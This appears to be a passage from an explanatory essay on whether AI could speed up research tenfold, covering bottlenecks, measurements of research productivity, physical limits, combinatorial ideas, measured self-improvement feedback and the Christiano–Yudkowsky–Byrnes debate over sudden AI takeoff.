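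Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 70 thinking and 30 waiting for an experiment. AI that thinks a hundred times faster cuts the 70 days to 0.7. The project now takes 30.7 days, so it is only 3.3 times as fast. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would take 30 days.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster, then

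Overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) applies the formula to science and notes that making 40% of the work 90 times faster speeds up the whole by only about 65%. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to accelerate at least 90% of the work.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that physical inputs matter, but they model them in a more forgiving way. They split research effort into thinking, C, and physical labour and equipment, P:

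S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

The exponent 0.7 comes from American data in which labour accounts for about 70% of research spending. If P stays fixed, a hundredfold increase in thinking raises research effort 25-fold and, after allowing for duplication, makes progress 11 times as fast. But in the 100-day project, where thinking is also 70% of the work, the same increase makes the work only 3.3 times as fast.

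The two calculations differ so much because MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula allows enough extra thought to compensate for any lack of equipment, while in the 100-day project nothing can replace the 30 days in the laboratory. Economists call inputs complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable, and the project is an extreme case.

With their formula, a tenfold speed-up initially requires about 80 times as much thinking instead of 21.5. After that, thinking has to grow by 57% a year, for a total increase of about 7,400 times over the decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for a 10,000-fold increase. Their conservative scenario is still a thousand times larger than that, so their conclusion would hold even if they were wrong about many details. But if most research resembles the 100-day project, even a ten-million-fold increase in thinking would not be enough.

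#### Better experiments and more laboratories

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that researchers could get much more out of each experiment. If experiments are scarce but thinking is plentiful, it is worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choosing the best experiment and analysing the results. AI systems could also search old data for things people missed, and in some fields they could replace experiments with simulations.

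This reply is stronger than the 100-day project suggests. Suppose a company tests ten drugs in patients for every one that works. If AI could predict which drugs would work, the company could produce ten times as many successful drugs from the same number of trials, even if each trial took as long as before. But these predictions would require knowledge of the human body that may itself have to come from experiments.

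AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, has predicted more than 200 million protein structures. Determining them in laboratories would have taken millions of researcher-years. But AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had already determined, and it does not fully explain how a protein folds or behaves.

People could also build more laboratories. Researchers whose desk work AI had taken over could run experiments under its guidance, and robots could eventually replace these researchers. If Binder is right that an automated economy can double every year with today's techniques, the stock of laboratory equipment could grow a thousandfold in a decade. Rapid growth without new ideas would then remove one of the main obstacles to finding them. But more equipment would not shorten an experiment that has to follow patients for five years.

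MacAskill and Moorhouse's least convincing reply is that there could be a century of progress overall even if medicine and particle physics stood still, as long as fields such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology advanced quickly enough. But a product usually becomes a smaller part of the economy as it gets cheaper. The Gradient gives the example of an economy that produces only essays and buildings. If AI makes writing a hundred times faster and leaves construction unchanged, the economy might only double in size, because people still need buildings. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede in a footnote that, for this reason, one cannot simply average progress across sectors. A century of progress in mathematics could leave much of daily life unchanged.

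#### Unwritten knowledge and slow institutions

Some knowledge is hard for AI to acquire because nobody has written it down. The Gradient points out that a detailed recipe and a good kitchen are not enough for a novice to cook a great dish. A laboratory technician may see from the look of a sample that something has gone wrong without being able to explain how they know. AI systems might have to learn such skills through practice, but a system that learned one could pass it on to all its copies.

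Institutions also take time. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, lists months of waiting for ethics committees, biosafety approvals and agreements to share data, as well as revisions to papers that can take years. Institutions can't shorten the time it takes a mouse to age, but they can shorten these delays if they have a strong enough reason. They don't always do so. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their final trial results.

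### When some tasks stay human

How much AI speeds up research depends heavily on how many tasks it leaves to people. In Asterisk's spring 2023 debate, the economist Matt Clancy uses a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which inventing a new technology requires completing every task on a long list. As in Binder's example of one task in twenty, displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks, so automating half the list doubles the speed of progress.

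Clancy then supposes that each year machines take over 1% of the tasks, while every task needs 1% more hours because innovation is getting harder. The two effects cancel, so growth stays at a steady 2%. He thinks this roughly describes the twentieth century, when dockworkers, assembly-line workers and people who did calculations by hand lost work to machines but growth did not speed up. In his model, explosive growth requires either much faster automation or the automation of every task.

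Tamay Besiroglu replies that partial automation can achieve much more than this. If AI could do 75% of all tasks, he estimates that ten times as many "digital workers" would have the same effect as doubling every human input. Developers could add those workers quickly because they would only need more chips. He thinks output could rise tenfold or even a hundredfold while people still did the remaining quarter of the tasks.

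His larger figure depends on abundant work on some tasks partly making up for scarce work on others, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula. If every task were strictly necessary, moving all workers to the last 25% of tasks would make progress four times as fast, and no number of digital workers could make it faster.

Clancy answers that companies could always have built more machines for the tasks they had already automated, yet growth didn't accelerate. Besiroglu thinks AI is different because earlier machines each automated a small part of production and required expensive reorganisation, whereas a general AI system could take over many tasks at once. He agrees that explosive growth most likely requires accelerating or full automation, so they disagree mostly about how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks. Assuming AI eventually automates the vast majority of them, Besiroglu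 sees a 65% chance that growth will be at least ten times today's rate for a decade, and Clancy sees a 10% to 20% chance.

How much AI speeds up discovery is likely to vary by field. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that the gain in any area depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. A mathematician who needs only a computer could benefit from AI far sooner than a chemist who shares one expensive instrument with twenty colleagues.

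### A million researchers at once

Progress might also slow down because some steps have to happen in order. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. However many of today's engineers work on this, they will not finish in ten minutes, because they have to think of a change, make it, test it and use the result to plan the next one.

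In MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation, S^0.75 keeps rising as S rises, so progress can become arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work at once. Trammell argues that the tools available at any time limit how many researchers can usefully work together, and he calls those tools "parallelization technology". An accurate simulator of a factory would raise the limit because engineers could test many changes at the same time. Software that stops a thousand AI agents from duplicating each other's work would also raise it.

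The outcome then depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual models still hold. If it rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than technology as a whole, progress still accelerates, but later. If it rises even more slowly, AI may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising. Nobody knows which case is right. Trammell suggests giving the same problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop helping. He still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion.

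MacAskill and Moorhouse had tested a related idea in a footnote, crediting it to Trammell. They assumed that the pace of progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort, and they ignored that ideas get harder to find. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then makes progress about 13 times as fast. Since effort reaches that level only at the end of the decade, the average speed-up would be about sevenfold. They admit that the case for a tenfold acceleration is no longer clear under this assumption, especially once ideas also get harder to find. The result therefore depends more on the assumed relationship between effort and progress than on their estimates of AI research effort.

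### Is AI research accelerating itself yet?

The aggressive scenario also requires AI to speed up its own improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this feedback is already strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating without growth in human labour or computing power.

They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. They estimate that making AI algorithms 1% more efficient raises the next models' scores by about 0.065 points, and that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient. Better models make AI research more productive, which improves algorithms further. For a 1% improvement to cause another at least as large, each point on the index must therefore raise research productivity by about 15% (1% divided by 0.065).

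Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing two models from the AI company Anthropic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear productivity gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

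At 9% per point, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to further improvements of about 0.6%, then 0.35%, and so on. Including the first 1%, these add up to about 2.4%. The feedback would more than double the effect of any outside improvement, but it could not sustain an acceleration by itself.

The true figure may be lower than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated their gains, and faster engineers do not speed up the parts of research that depend on computing power. But 9% is an average since early 2025, so it could also hide a recent increase. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding systems internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.

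The 15% threshold is also uncertain, because it assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, while the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues review range from 1.5 to 10 times. If the true rate were 10 and research effort still tripled every year, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. Their finding that AI has not reached a self-sustaining acceleration is therefore a reasonable best guess, but a higher value for this poorly measured rate could reverse it.

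Forethought's more optimistic report on software feedback covers what would happen once AI had fully automated AI research. Cunningham and colleagues measure the feedback while people still do much of the work, so both findings could be right. They also warn that any acceleration might remain narrow. AI could become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result quickly, without becoming much better at the messier work of other sciences. Even within AI research, a program that already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

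MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario could happen even if AI didn't accelerate its own development, but it requires the computing power for running AI to double every year for a decade. That growth depends partly on politics. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

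## The case that the remaining ideas are too hard or too few

MacAskill and Moorhouse assume in their equation that more research always produces more ideas. Sceptics doubt it would produce enough of them. Some think each new idea will take too much work. Others think few important ideas are left, or that today's technologies are already close to physical limits.

The claims that the remaining ideas are too hard to find and that too few of them remain often appear together, but they have very different consequences. If ideas only get harder to find, progress can still be very fast as long as total research effort grows faster than the effort each advance requires. But no amount of research can find ideas that don't exist, or make an electric motor more than 100% efficient.

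In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad relies heavily on the argument that each new idea takes more effort to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting any fish back. The fish in shallow water bite easily and are caught first, and the rest are deeper and warier, so each catch takes longer. A better angler will catch more of them, but the easy fish are still gone. Thorstad therefore expects AI researchers to face falling returns just as human researchers do.

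Thorstad argues against the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In Bostrom's model, for example, an AI system takes seven and a half months to become twice as intelligent. Just before 18 months it is a thousand times as intelligent as at the start, and at 18 months the equation gives infinity. He thinks such claims need very strong evidence, because rapid growth often levels off. In 1960, a model of population growth implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

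Thorstad accepts that falling returns may do little to stop research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A century of progress at the usual rate would make technology about 3.5 times as productive, far less than many orders of magnitude. His argument is therefore much stronger against an endless intelligence explosion than against a century of progress in a decade.

### Measuring research productivity

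Much of the evidence that new ideas take increasing research effort to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper usually defines research productivity as the yearly percentage improvement in a technology divided by the effective number of researchers. The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a highly educated worker. A company that spends $80 million a year on research when such workers earn $80,000 a year has 1,000 effective researchers, even if half the money goes on equipment.

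Computer chips are their best-known example. The number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip has doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Between 1971 and 2014, the effective number of researchers behind these doublings rose more than 18-fold. The number of transistors kept growing at the same percentage rate, so each researcher was about one-eighteenth as productive in 2014 as in 1971.

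The size of the fall depends on how one counts researchers. In their *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019), Bloom and colleagues repeat the calculation using economic output per person instead of graduates' wages. Research productivity in chips then falls by 5.6% a year, or about 11-fold over the period. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, point out that another of the original estimates, which leaves out companies' research on things other than semiconductors, gives only an eightfold rise in researchers. An 18-fold rise is therefore a high estimate, though an eightfold rise is still large.

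This table gives some of the appendix's results when output per person replaces the wage. The last column, calculated from the appendix's estimates of diminishing returns, is how much research productivity falls each time the technology doubles:

| What improved | Period | Fall in research productivity per year | Time to halve | Fall per doubling of the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 5.6% | 12 years | 1.15-fold |
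| US agricultural productivity | 1970–2007 | 2.4% | 28 years | 2.8-fold |
| US corn yields (two measures of research) | 1969–2009 | 5.0% or 8.7% | 14 or 8 years | 13-fold or 79-fold |
| Productivity of the US economy | 1930–2015 | 4.4% | 16 years | 6-fold |

Research productivity fell at similar yearly rates in chips and in the whole economy. Each doubling of the economy's productivity multiplied the research needed for further growth by about six, compared with an increase of only about 15% for each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The yearly rates were similar because the number of transistors doubled more than 20 times, while the economy's productivity doubled only once or twice.

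One exception to the general decline is cotton, where research productivity rose by 2.4% a year by one of the two measures. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues compare spending on drug research with the number of new drugs that American regulators approve. Research productivity by this measure fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, but by 2014 it had recovered to about a fifth of its 1970 level. A count of approvals treats a breakthrough and a minor drug alike, so they also estimate the years of life gained from falling death rates. Research productivity by that measure fell too, by 1.2-fold to 25-fold depending on the disease and the method.

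### Objections to the measurements

Bloom and colleagues usually measure progress in percentages, which can make steady progress look like falling research productivity. Clancy gives the example of American corn in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD. From 1980 to 2008, research effort was roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. Because yields grew from about 100 bushels per acre to 150, the same annual gain fell from 1.5% to 1%, and by this measure the researchers became less productive. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asked why percentage growth should be the benchmark at all.

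The choice matters even more for chips. The yearly increase in transistors per chip was over a million times larger in 2014 than in 1971. Guzey and colleagues calculate that if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold. They also object that Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentages for chips and crops but in years of life for medicine, then treat the results as comparable.

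This is a good objection to the phrase "ideas are getting harder to find", since nobody has counted the ideas. It matters less for forecasting, because both descriptions fit the same history of chips and a forecast of a century's growth in a decade is about percentage growth.

The objection to the economy-wide figure is more serious, because MacAskill and Moorhouse take their own estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find from the same work. The figure relies on total factor productivity, which can change for reasons that have little to do with invention. Guzey and colleagues note that it fell by about 2% in the United States between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose 38-fold. In Italy, it was lower in 2019 than in 1970. Total factor productivity also misses most of the value of free products such as Wikipedia. If it leaves out a lot of invention, research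 has been more productive than it appears, and the difficulty of finding new ideas may be rising more slowly than MacAskill and Moorhouse assume.

Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object instead that Bloom and colleagues compare each year's productivity growth with the number of researchers in the same year. But research adds to a stock of knowledge that can raise productivity over a long period. A new line of corn that breeders start work on today may not reach most farms for many years.

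Later studies have mostly found the same pattern as Bloom and colleagues. Clancy reports that Boeing and Hünermund found it among companies in China and Germany, and that Miyagawa and Ishikawa found it, with some exceptions, in a wider set of countries and industries between 1996 and 2015. He concludes that steady percentage growth has nearly always required more and more research, but he leaves the cause open. Discoveries may be getting inherently harder, or the cause may be an ageing scientific workforce, companies' retreat from basic science, or researchers caring too much about citations. If the cause is an ageing workforce, it would not affect research done by AI.

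### More research for each gain

The history of chips also shows that progress need not slow when each advance takes more research. Research productivity fell for over 40 years, but companies hired enough researchers to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip.

Suppose chipmakers had wanted to fit those 43 years of progress into 4.3 years. If researchers never duplicated each other's work, ten times as many could have made progress ten times as fast. To keep up with falling returns, their number would then have had to grow 18-fold over the 4.3 years, reaching 180 times its original level. No human workforce could grow that quickly, but in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, research effort rises ten-million-fold in a decade.

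The sceptical case is stronger if more thinking doesn't amount to more research effort. Magnus Vinding, a critic of growth-explosion forecasts, argues that human thought is only one bottleneck among many. Better chips, for example, also depend on better machines to make them. Computers have been far better than people at calculation since about 1950, yet world economic growth slowed from more than 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. The world economy has doubled about three times since 1960, and Vinding says no earlier run of three doublings ended with slower growth than it began with.

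Some of this slowdown comes from slower population growth, though. Calculation is also only a small part of research, so AI that could do all the thinking would be a much bigger change than a faster calculator. Vinding regards each of his trends as weak evidence on its own but finds them fairly compelling together. They are a good reason to doubt that software alone could produce explosive growth, but they are less informative about an economy like Binder's, in which robots also build more machines and power stations.

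Thorstad argues that extra computing power also improves performance less than people expect. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. In each, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. If intelligence behaves in the same way, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

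But linear growth on one scale can be exponential on another, as with corn. In chess, a player with a 400-point advantage in Elo rating should score about ten points for each point the opponent scores, and one with an 800-point advantage should score about a hundred. A chess program whose rating climbs in a straight line is therefore improving exponentially by this ratio. Thorstad reasonably invites his opponents to propose a better measure of intelligence, but without one we can't tell from the survey whether extra intelligence is getting scarcer.

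### Technologies near their limits

Physical limits are a bigger problem than rising costs because no amount of research can remove them. According to Thorstad, the transistors in the best chips are about ten times as wide as a typical atom. If engineers could shrink them to the width of one atom, a flat chip would hold about a hundred times as many. That is fewer than seven doublings, and quantum effects would interfere sooner. Another 43 years of Moore's law would take more than 20 doublings, which smaller transistors cannot provide.

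Vinding thinks this limit is already slowing progress in computer hardware. When he wrote, the fastest supercomputer was about a tenth as fast as the trend from 1993 to 2013 predicted, and he expected slower hardware progress to slow software progress too. AI software has not slowed in this way so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that it was still becoming more efficient very quickly in 2025. Even if transistors stop shrinking, developers can buy more chips and write better software. Chips can also improve in other ways, and Clancy cites an essay in which Kressel finds robust progress in areas such as energy efficiency.

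Some older technologies have very little room left to improve. Vinding quotes the physicist Tom Murphy, who notes that electric motors, pumps and power lines often operate at around 90% efficiency. A perfect motor would do only about 11% more work than a 90% efficient one with the same electricity.

Smelting iron and aluminium also takes a minimum amount of energy that no invention can reduce, because the metal has to be separated from the oxygen in its ore. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that smelting either metal now takes at most about twice this thermodynamic minimum. Future smelters could therefore save at most about half of the energy now used per tonne.

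Other technologies have much more room to improve. One reader answered Vinding with the example of a heat pump, which moves heat into a house from the colder air outside. When it is 10°C colder outside than inside, a perfect heat pump would deliver about 30 units of heat for each unit of electricity, but current ones deliver about four. Crushing rock, which mines do on a huge scale, is only about 1% efficient. Learning may have the most room to improve, if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about how inefficiently language models learn.

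A limit on one step of production also leaves other ways to improve. If engineers design a car that needs half as much aluminium, they save as much smelting energy as they would by halving the energy needed per tonne. An economy can also build more smelters, as Binder's does, without making any of them more efficient. Physical limits can rule out particular improvements, but only limits in a great many fields at once would hold back the whole economy.

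### How many ideas are left

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, the economist Robert Gordon argues that many of the key innovations of 1870 to 1970 could happen only once. For example, the telegraph and telephone let people send messages at close to the speed of light, so no later invention can increase the speed of messages by as much.

Tyler Cowen, another economist, thinks the slowdown is temporary. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the Progress Forum, contrasts Gordon's pessimism with Cowen's promise, in the subtitle of his book *The Great Stagnation*, that America "will (eventually) feel better". A shortage of ideas is only part of Cowen's explanation, since the "low-hanging fruit" he believes America has used up also includes free land and bright children who had little schooling.

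Clancy reviews several signs that important discoveries are getting rarer in science. Before the 1970s, nearly 90% of Nobel Prizes in the sciences went to work published in the previous 20 years. The share is now closer to 50%. Milojević counted the distinct phrases in equal-sized samples of titles of scientific papers and found that the number had been falling since 2005, after rising for a century. This is some evidence that scientists are exploring a narrower range of ideas. But they may be crowding into the same fields for the money and citations, so it isn't evidence that no other ideas exist.

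The same uncertainty applies to Thorstad's pond. If an angler catches fewer fish each day, the pond may be nearly empty, or it may hold thousands of fish in deep water. A better net would hardly help in the first case but would help a great deal in the second. There may also be other ponds. Guzey and colleagues point out that nobody could have predicted the transistor by measuring progress in vacuum tubes, which computers used before transistors. Gordon is surely right that some advances can't be repeated, but he can't take into account advances that nobody has thought of yet.

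#### Combining old ideas

Martin Weitzman's "Recombinant Growth" (1998) offers a theoretical reason to think that ideas won't run out. New ideas often come from combining old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties, and each new idea can then combine with all the others. From 100 ideas, people can form

100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs

and

100 × 99 × 98 / 6 = 161,700 groups of three

Adding one idea to a stock of 100 creates 100 new pairs and 4,950 new groups of three. The number of combinations soon grows much faster than the number of people who could try them. Weitzman concluded that people's capacity to develop promising ideas, rather than the supply of ideas, may limit growth.

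However, most combinations are useless. If one in a million is valuable, the 166,650 pairs and groups of three will probably contain none. Even if good combinations are more common, the best one found so far improves slowly as people try more. Suppose each combination has a random quality score averaging 10 points, and every 7 extra points halves the number of combinations that score at least that high. On average, the best of the 4,950 pairs will score about 91 points and the best of the 161,700 groups of three about 126. Testing 33 times as many combinations raises the best score by less than 40%.

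Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, works out when combinations can nevertheless sustain growth in "Recipes and Economic Growth". If a recipe can use any number of ingredients, N ingredients make 2^N possible recipes, because each ingredient is either in or out. With qualities like those in the example, the best score rises with the logarithm of the number of recipes:

Best score ≈ 10 × ln(2^N) ≈ 6.9 × N

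Doubling the number of ingredients therefore makes the best recipe about twice as good. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, so does the quality of the best recipe, even though outstanding recipes are extremely rare.

Jones's result assumes that people can evaluate all the recipes. With 100 ingredients there are about 10^30 of them, and testing a billion a second would take around 40 trillion years. Researchers therefore need enough understanding to ignore nearly all the bad combinations without trying them. The number of combinations is a good reason to doubt that people will soon run out of things to try, but it does not show that the good combinations are within reach, even for a much larger research workforce.

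## Whether a large undiscovered idea would already have been found

The fourth position is about a single missing idea that would matter more than thousands of ordinary ones, whereas Weitzman and Jones were concerned with large numbers of ideas. People argue about this mostly in AI, where companies spend billions of dollars on research and anyone who found a far better method could become very rich. It would be strange for such a large search to miss something so valuable.

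### Why a cruder version should come first

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that AI will probably improve without a sudden jump. ("Takeoff" is AI's rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it.) He reasons that it is usually easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. If many companies want a machine that can do all of a scientist's job, a machine that can do most of it would also be very valuable, so somebody will probably build that first. The complete version will then be only a little better than what people already have.

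Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this essay online. Christiano imagines a company raising money to train an AI that could take over the world. He argues that someone could have raised half as much six months earlier to train an AI that merely transformed the world, and earned enormous profits for those six months.

This is the efficient-search claim applied to AI, and Christiano uses it to argue against sudden progress, not against fast progress. He predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than today. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, which criticises part of his reasoning, notes that even his gradual scenario is much faster than any mainstream view predicts. He still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky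 Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Hanson had reached a similar conclusion in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He thought intelligence was messy and made of many parts, and he doubted that one team would invent AGI as a single product at a particular time. Suppose a mind had 50 parts, each of which made it 10% more capable. Together they would make it about 117 times as capable (1.1^50), but a team that discovered one part before everybody else would be only 10% ahead.

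### When the last piece matters most

Yudkowsky accepts that slightly worse versions usually come first, but he denies that they have nearly as much effect as the better ones. About an hour before physicists in Chicago had the first working nuclear reactor, they had a pile that could almost sustain a chain reaction, but it was no use as a power source.

A nuclear chain reaction grows only if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, and small differences around that threshold have large effects. At 0.999 new neutrons each, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 generations, while at 1.001 it grows about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves itself could cross a similar threshold, perhaps within a month of being mediocre at doing so.

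Christiano could also use the same arithmetic in reply. Cunningham and colleagues' estimates imply a ratio of about 0.6 for AI research, so feedback multiplies the effect of an improvement by only about 2.5. At 0.9 it would multiply the effect by 10, and at 0.99 by 100. If the ratio rises gradually, people will see AI progress speed up a great deal before the ratio reaches 1. The speedup would come as a surprise only if something raised the ratio very quickly, which a single large idea might do.

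Yudkowsky also cites Bitcoin. Nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin that had all but one of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. His main example is human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours, yet they have not built even a crude spacecraft. A fairly small change to the brain seems to have produced an ability that works for farming, chemistry and nuclear physics.

Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, so it could easily pass over a small change that would have made them good at science. AI companies do try to make their systems useful, and would look for a similar change in their systems early. Yudkowsky answers that the change was still available to evolution, and that engineers could come across something similar.

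Human evolution shows that a small change in design can have enormous effects, but it doesn't show that people looking for such a change would find it all at once. Yudkowsky allows that the training methods behind language models might follow a smoother path. In 2021 he asked what kind of AI could have a huge economic impact without being general enough to improve itself. Language models have since become useful for programming and research but still fall short of AGI. This looks more like Christiano's picture than Yudkowsky's, although world output is nowhere near doubling in four years.

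### The human cortex as an existence proof

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, thinks we can learn little from the success of language models, because he expects a different kind of AI to replace them. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden rise to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything.) He doesn't believe language models will ever be able to found a company and build it into a billion-dollar business without human help. Since people can do this, he reasons that some algorithm can too.

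Byrnes thinks the most important part of that algorithm is in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and he regards it all as more or less one learning algorithm. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the human genome, which is rather small. It also had little time to evolve after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet the same design learns to speak, drive and do physics without anyone modifying it for each task.

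Byrnes concludes from this that there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered. Once researchers have a version that does anything impressive, he guesses that they will need only 0 to 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence. Ten people could do that in three years at most. He contrasts this with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which crossing the same gap takes millions of person-years of research. The jump would be sudden even if the AI did not improve itself.

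Byrnes gives several reasons why it might take so few people. An AI that learned as people do would have to learn everything from scratch, so most of the difficulty would come before it did anything impressive. After that, its developers could give it more artificial neurons, run it faster and make copies that share what they learn. They could also draw on about 100,000 papers describing the brain in great detail. Byrnes calls these a "neuroscience overhang", because they would become much more useful once somebody understood in outline how the brain works.

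In a reply to the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that the last stage would be so short. Language models also have a simple core, which he thinks a 30-page guide could explain, but it took years of research to make them as good as they are. He expects the first brain-like systems to be perhaps a thousand times less efficient than the brain. He thinks developers would run them on huge clusters of chips, combine them with language models and start using them for AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a single chip.

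The two men disagree about what to learn from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games by playing against itself. Byrnes notes that reaching the level of a skilled human player took a lot of work, and going far beyond it took very little more. Greenblatt estimates that this second step took 30 to 300 times more computation in Go. Both claims can be true, since buying more computation takes money and chips but hardly any new ideas.

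### Byrnes's answer to "someone would have found it"

Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when people could have developed them many years earlier. He offers a few exceptions, including wheeled suitcases, but relies more on cases in which the problem was hard.

Anyone who proves the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, has long stood to win a million dollars and become famous, but nobody has claimed the prize. Byrnes doesn't think we can assume that billions of dollars of corporate research would have produced a proof by now. The proof might still be short and simple, because many proofs look simple only once somebody has found them. Similarly, statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others worked out a clear framework.

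Missing background knowledge can also delay a discovery. Nobody could have built a nuclear reactor in 1900, however much money they had, because physicists did not yet understand the nucleus. Byrnes suggests that researchers could likewise be missing a principle they need to build a better kind of AI.

He regards the cortex as his strongest reply. Researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand it, and have produced dozens of theories that contradict each other. If one of those theories were correct and complete, someone could turn it into a program that does what people do. Nobody has done this, so there is at least one important learning algorithm left to discover.

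This is a strong argument if the cortex works very differently from today's AI. Some of his critics think language models may already learn in much the same way as the cortex, so that AGI will need a few additions to them rather than a fundamentally new method. If they are right, it would be a mistake to count the whole difference between a brain and a language model as one undiscovered idea.

Even if Byrnes is right, his replies are mostly compatible with the efficient-search claim, which covers only ideas within reach. An algorithm that thousands of neuroscientists have failed to work out may not have been within reach. A thorough search could therefore miss a very large idea for decades, and somebody could still find it next year.

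### What a long failure tells us

How surprising it is that nobody has found an idea depends on how likely people were to find it. Suppose the chance is p each year. The idea then stays unfound for t years with probability

(1 − p)^t

If an idea has a 10% chance of being found each year, the chance that it stays unfound for 30 years is 0.9^30, or about 4%. If the yearly chance is 1%, it is 0.99^30, or about 74%. So 30 years without a discovery is strong evidence that no easily found idea exists, but only weak evidence against one that is very hard to find.

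The conclusion also depends on the prior, which is how likely you thought it was that the idea existed before you learned about the failed search. Say the prior was 50% and p is 1%. There was a 37% chance that the idea existed and stayed hidden (0.5 × 0.74) and a 50% chance that it didn't exist. Given that nobody has found it, the probability that it exists is 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.5), or 43%. Other priors give very different answers:

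| Prior probability that the idea exists | After 30 years of failure, if p = 10% | After 30 years of failure, if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 8% |
| 50% | 4% | 43% |
| 90% | 28% | 87% |

Christiano's view of crowded, profitable fields implies that a large idea, if one existed, would probably have been found already. Byrnes uses the Riemann hypothesis to argue that such an idea would probably still be undiscovered, and the cortex to argue that one is likely to exist in the first place. They could therefore agree on every fact about the history of AI and still disagree about whether a large idea remains to be found.

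Even someone who is certain that the idea exists can learn from the failure to find it, which suggests that it is hard to find. Suppose you began by thinking that p, the yearly chance of discovery, was equally likely to be 10% or 1%. After 30 years without success, the probability that p is 1% rises to about 95%, and the chance of a discovery in the next ten years is only about 13%. So even if the cortex is a good reason to believe in a better algorithm, the failure to understand the cortex is a reason not to expect that algorithm soon.

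However, p has probably not stayed the same. Byrnes points out that deep learning, the family of methods behind today's AI, was a minor field as recently as 2012. If the serious search began only then, it had lasted 13 years when he wrote, and an idea with a 10% chance of discovery each year would have had a 25% chance of remaining undiscovered. Most of the money has also gone into language models. Researchers would struggle to attract attention to a rival method until it could do something that language models can't.

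More researchers could raise p a good deal. If the chance is now 1% a year and AI systems provide ten times as much independent research effort, it becomes about 10% a year, and the chance of a discovery within ten years rises from 10% to 63%. This assumes that the AI systems don't all look in the same places. If they don't, even a very hard idea could turn up during a research boom like the one MacAskill and Moorhouse describe.

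### How existing computers would make the jump larger

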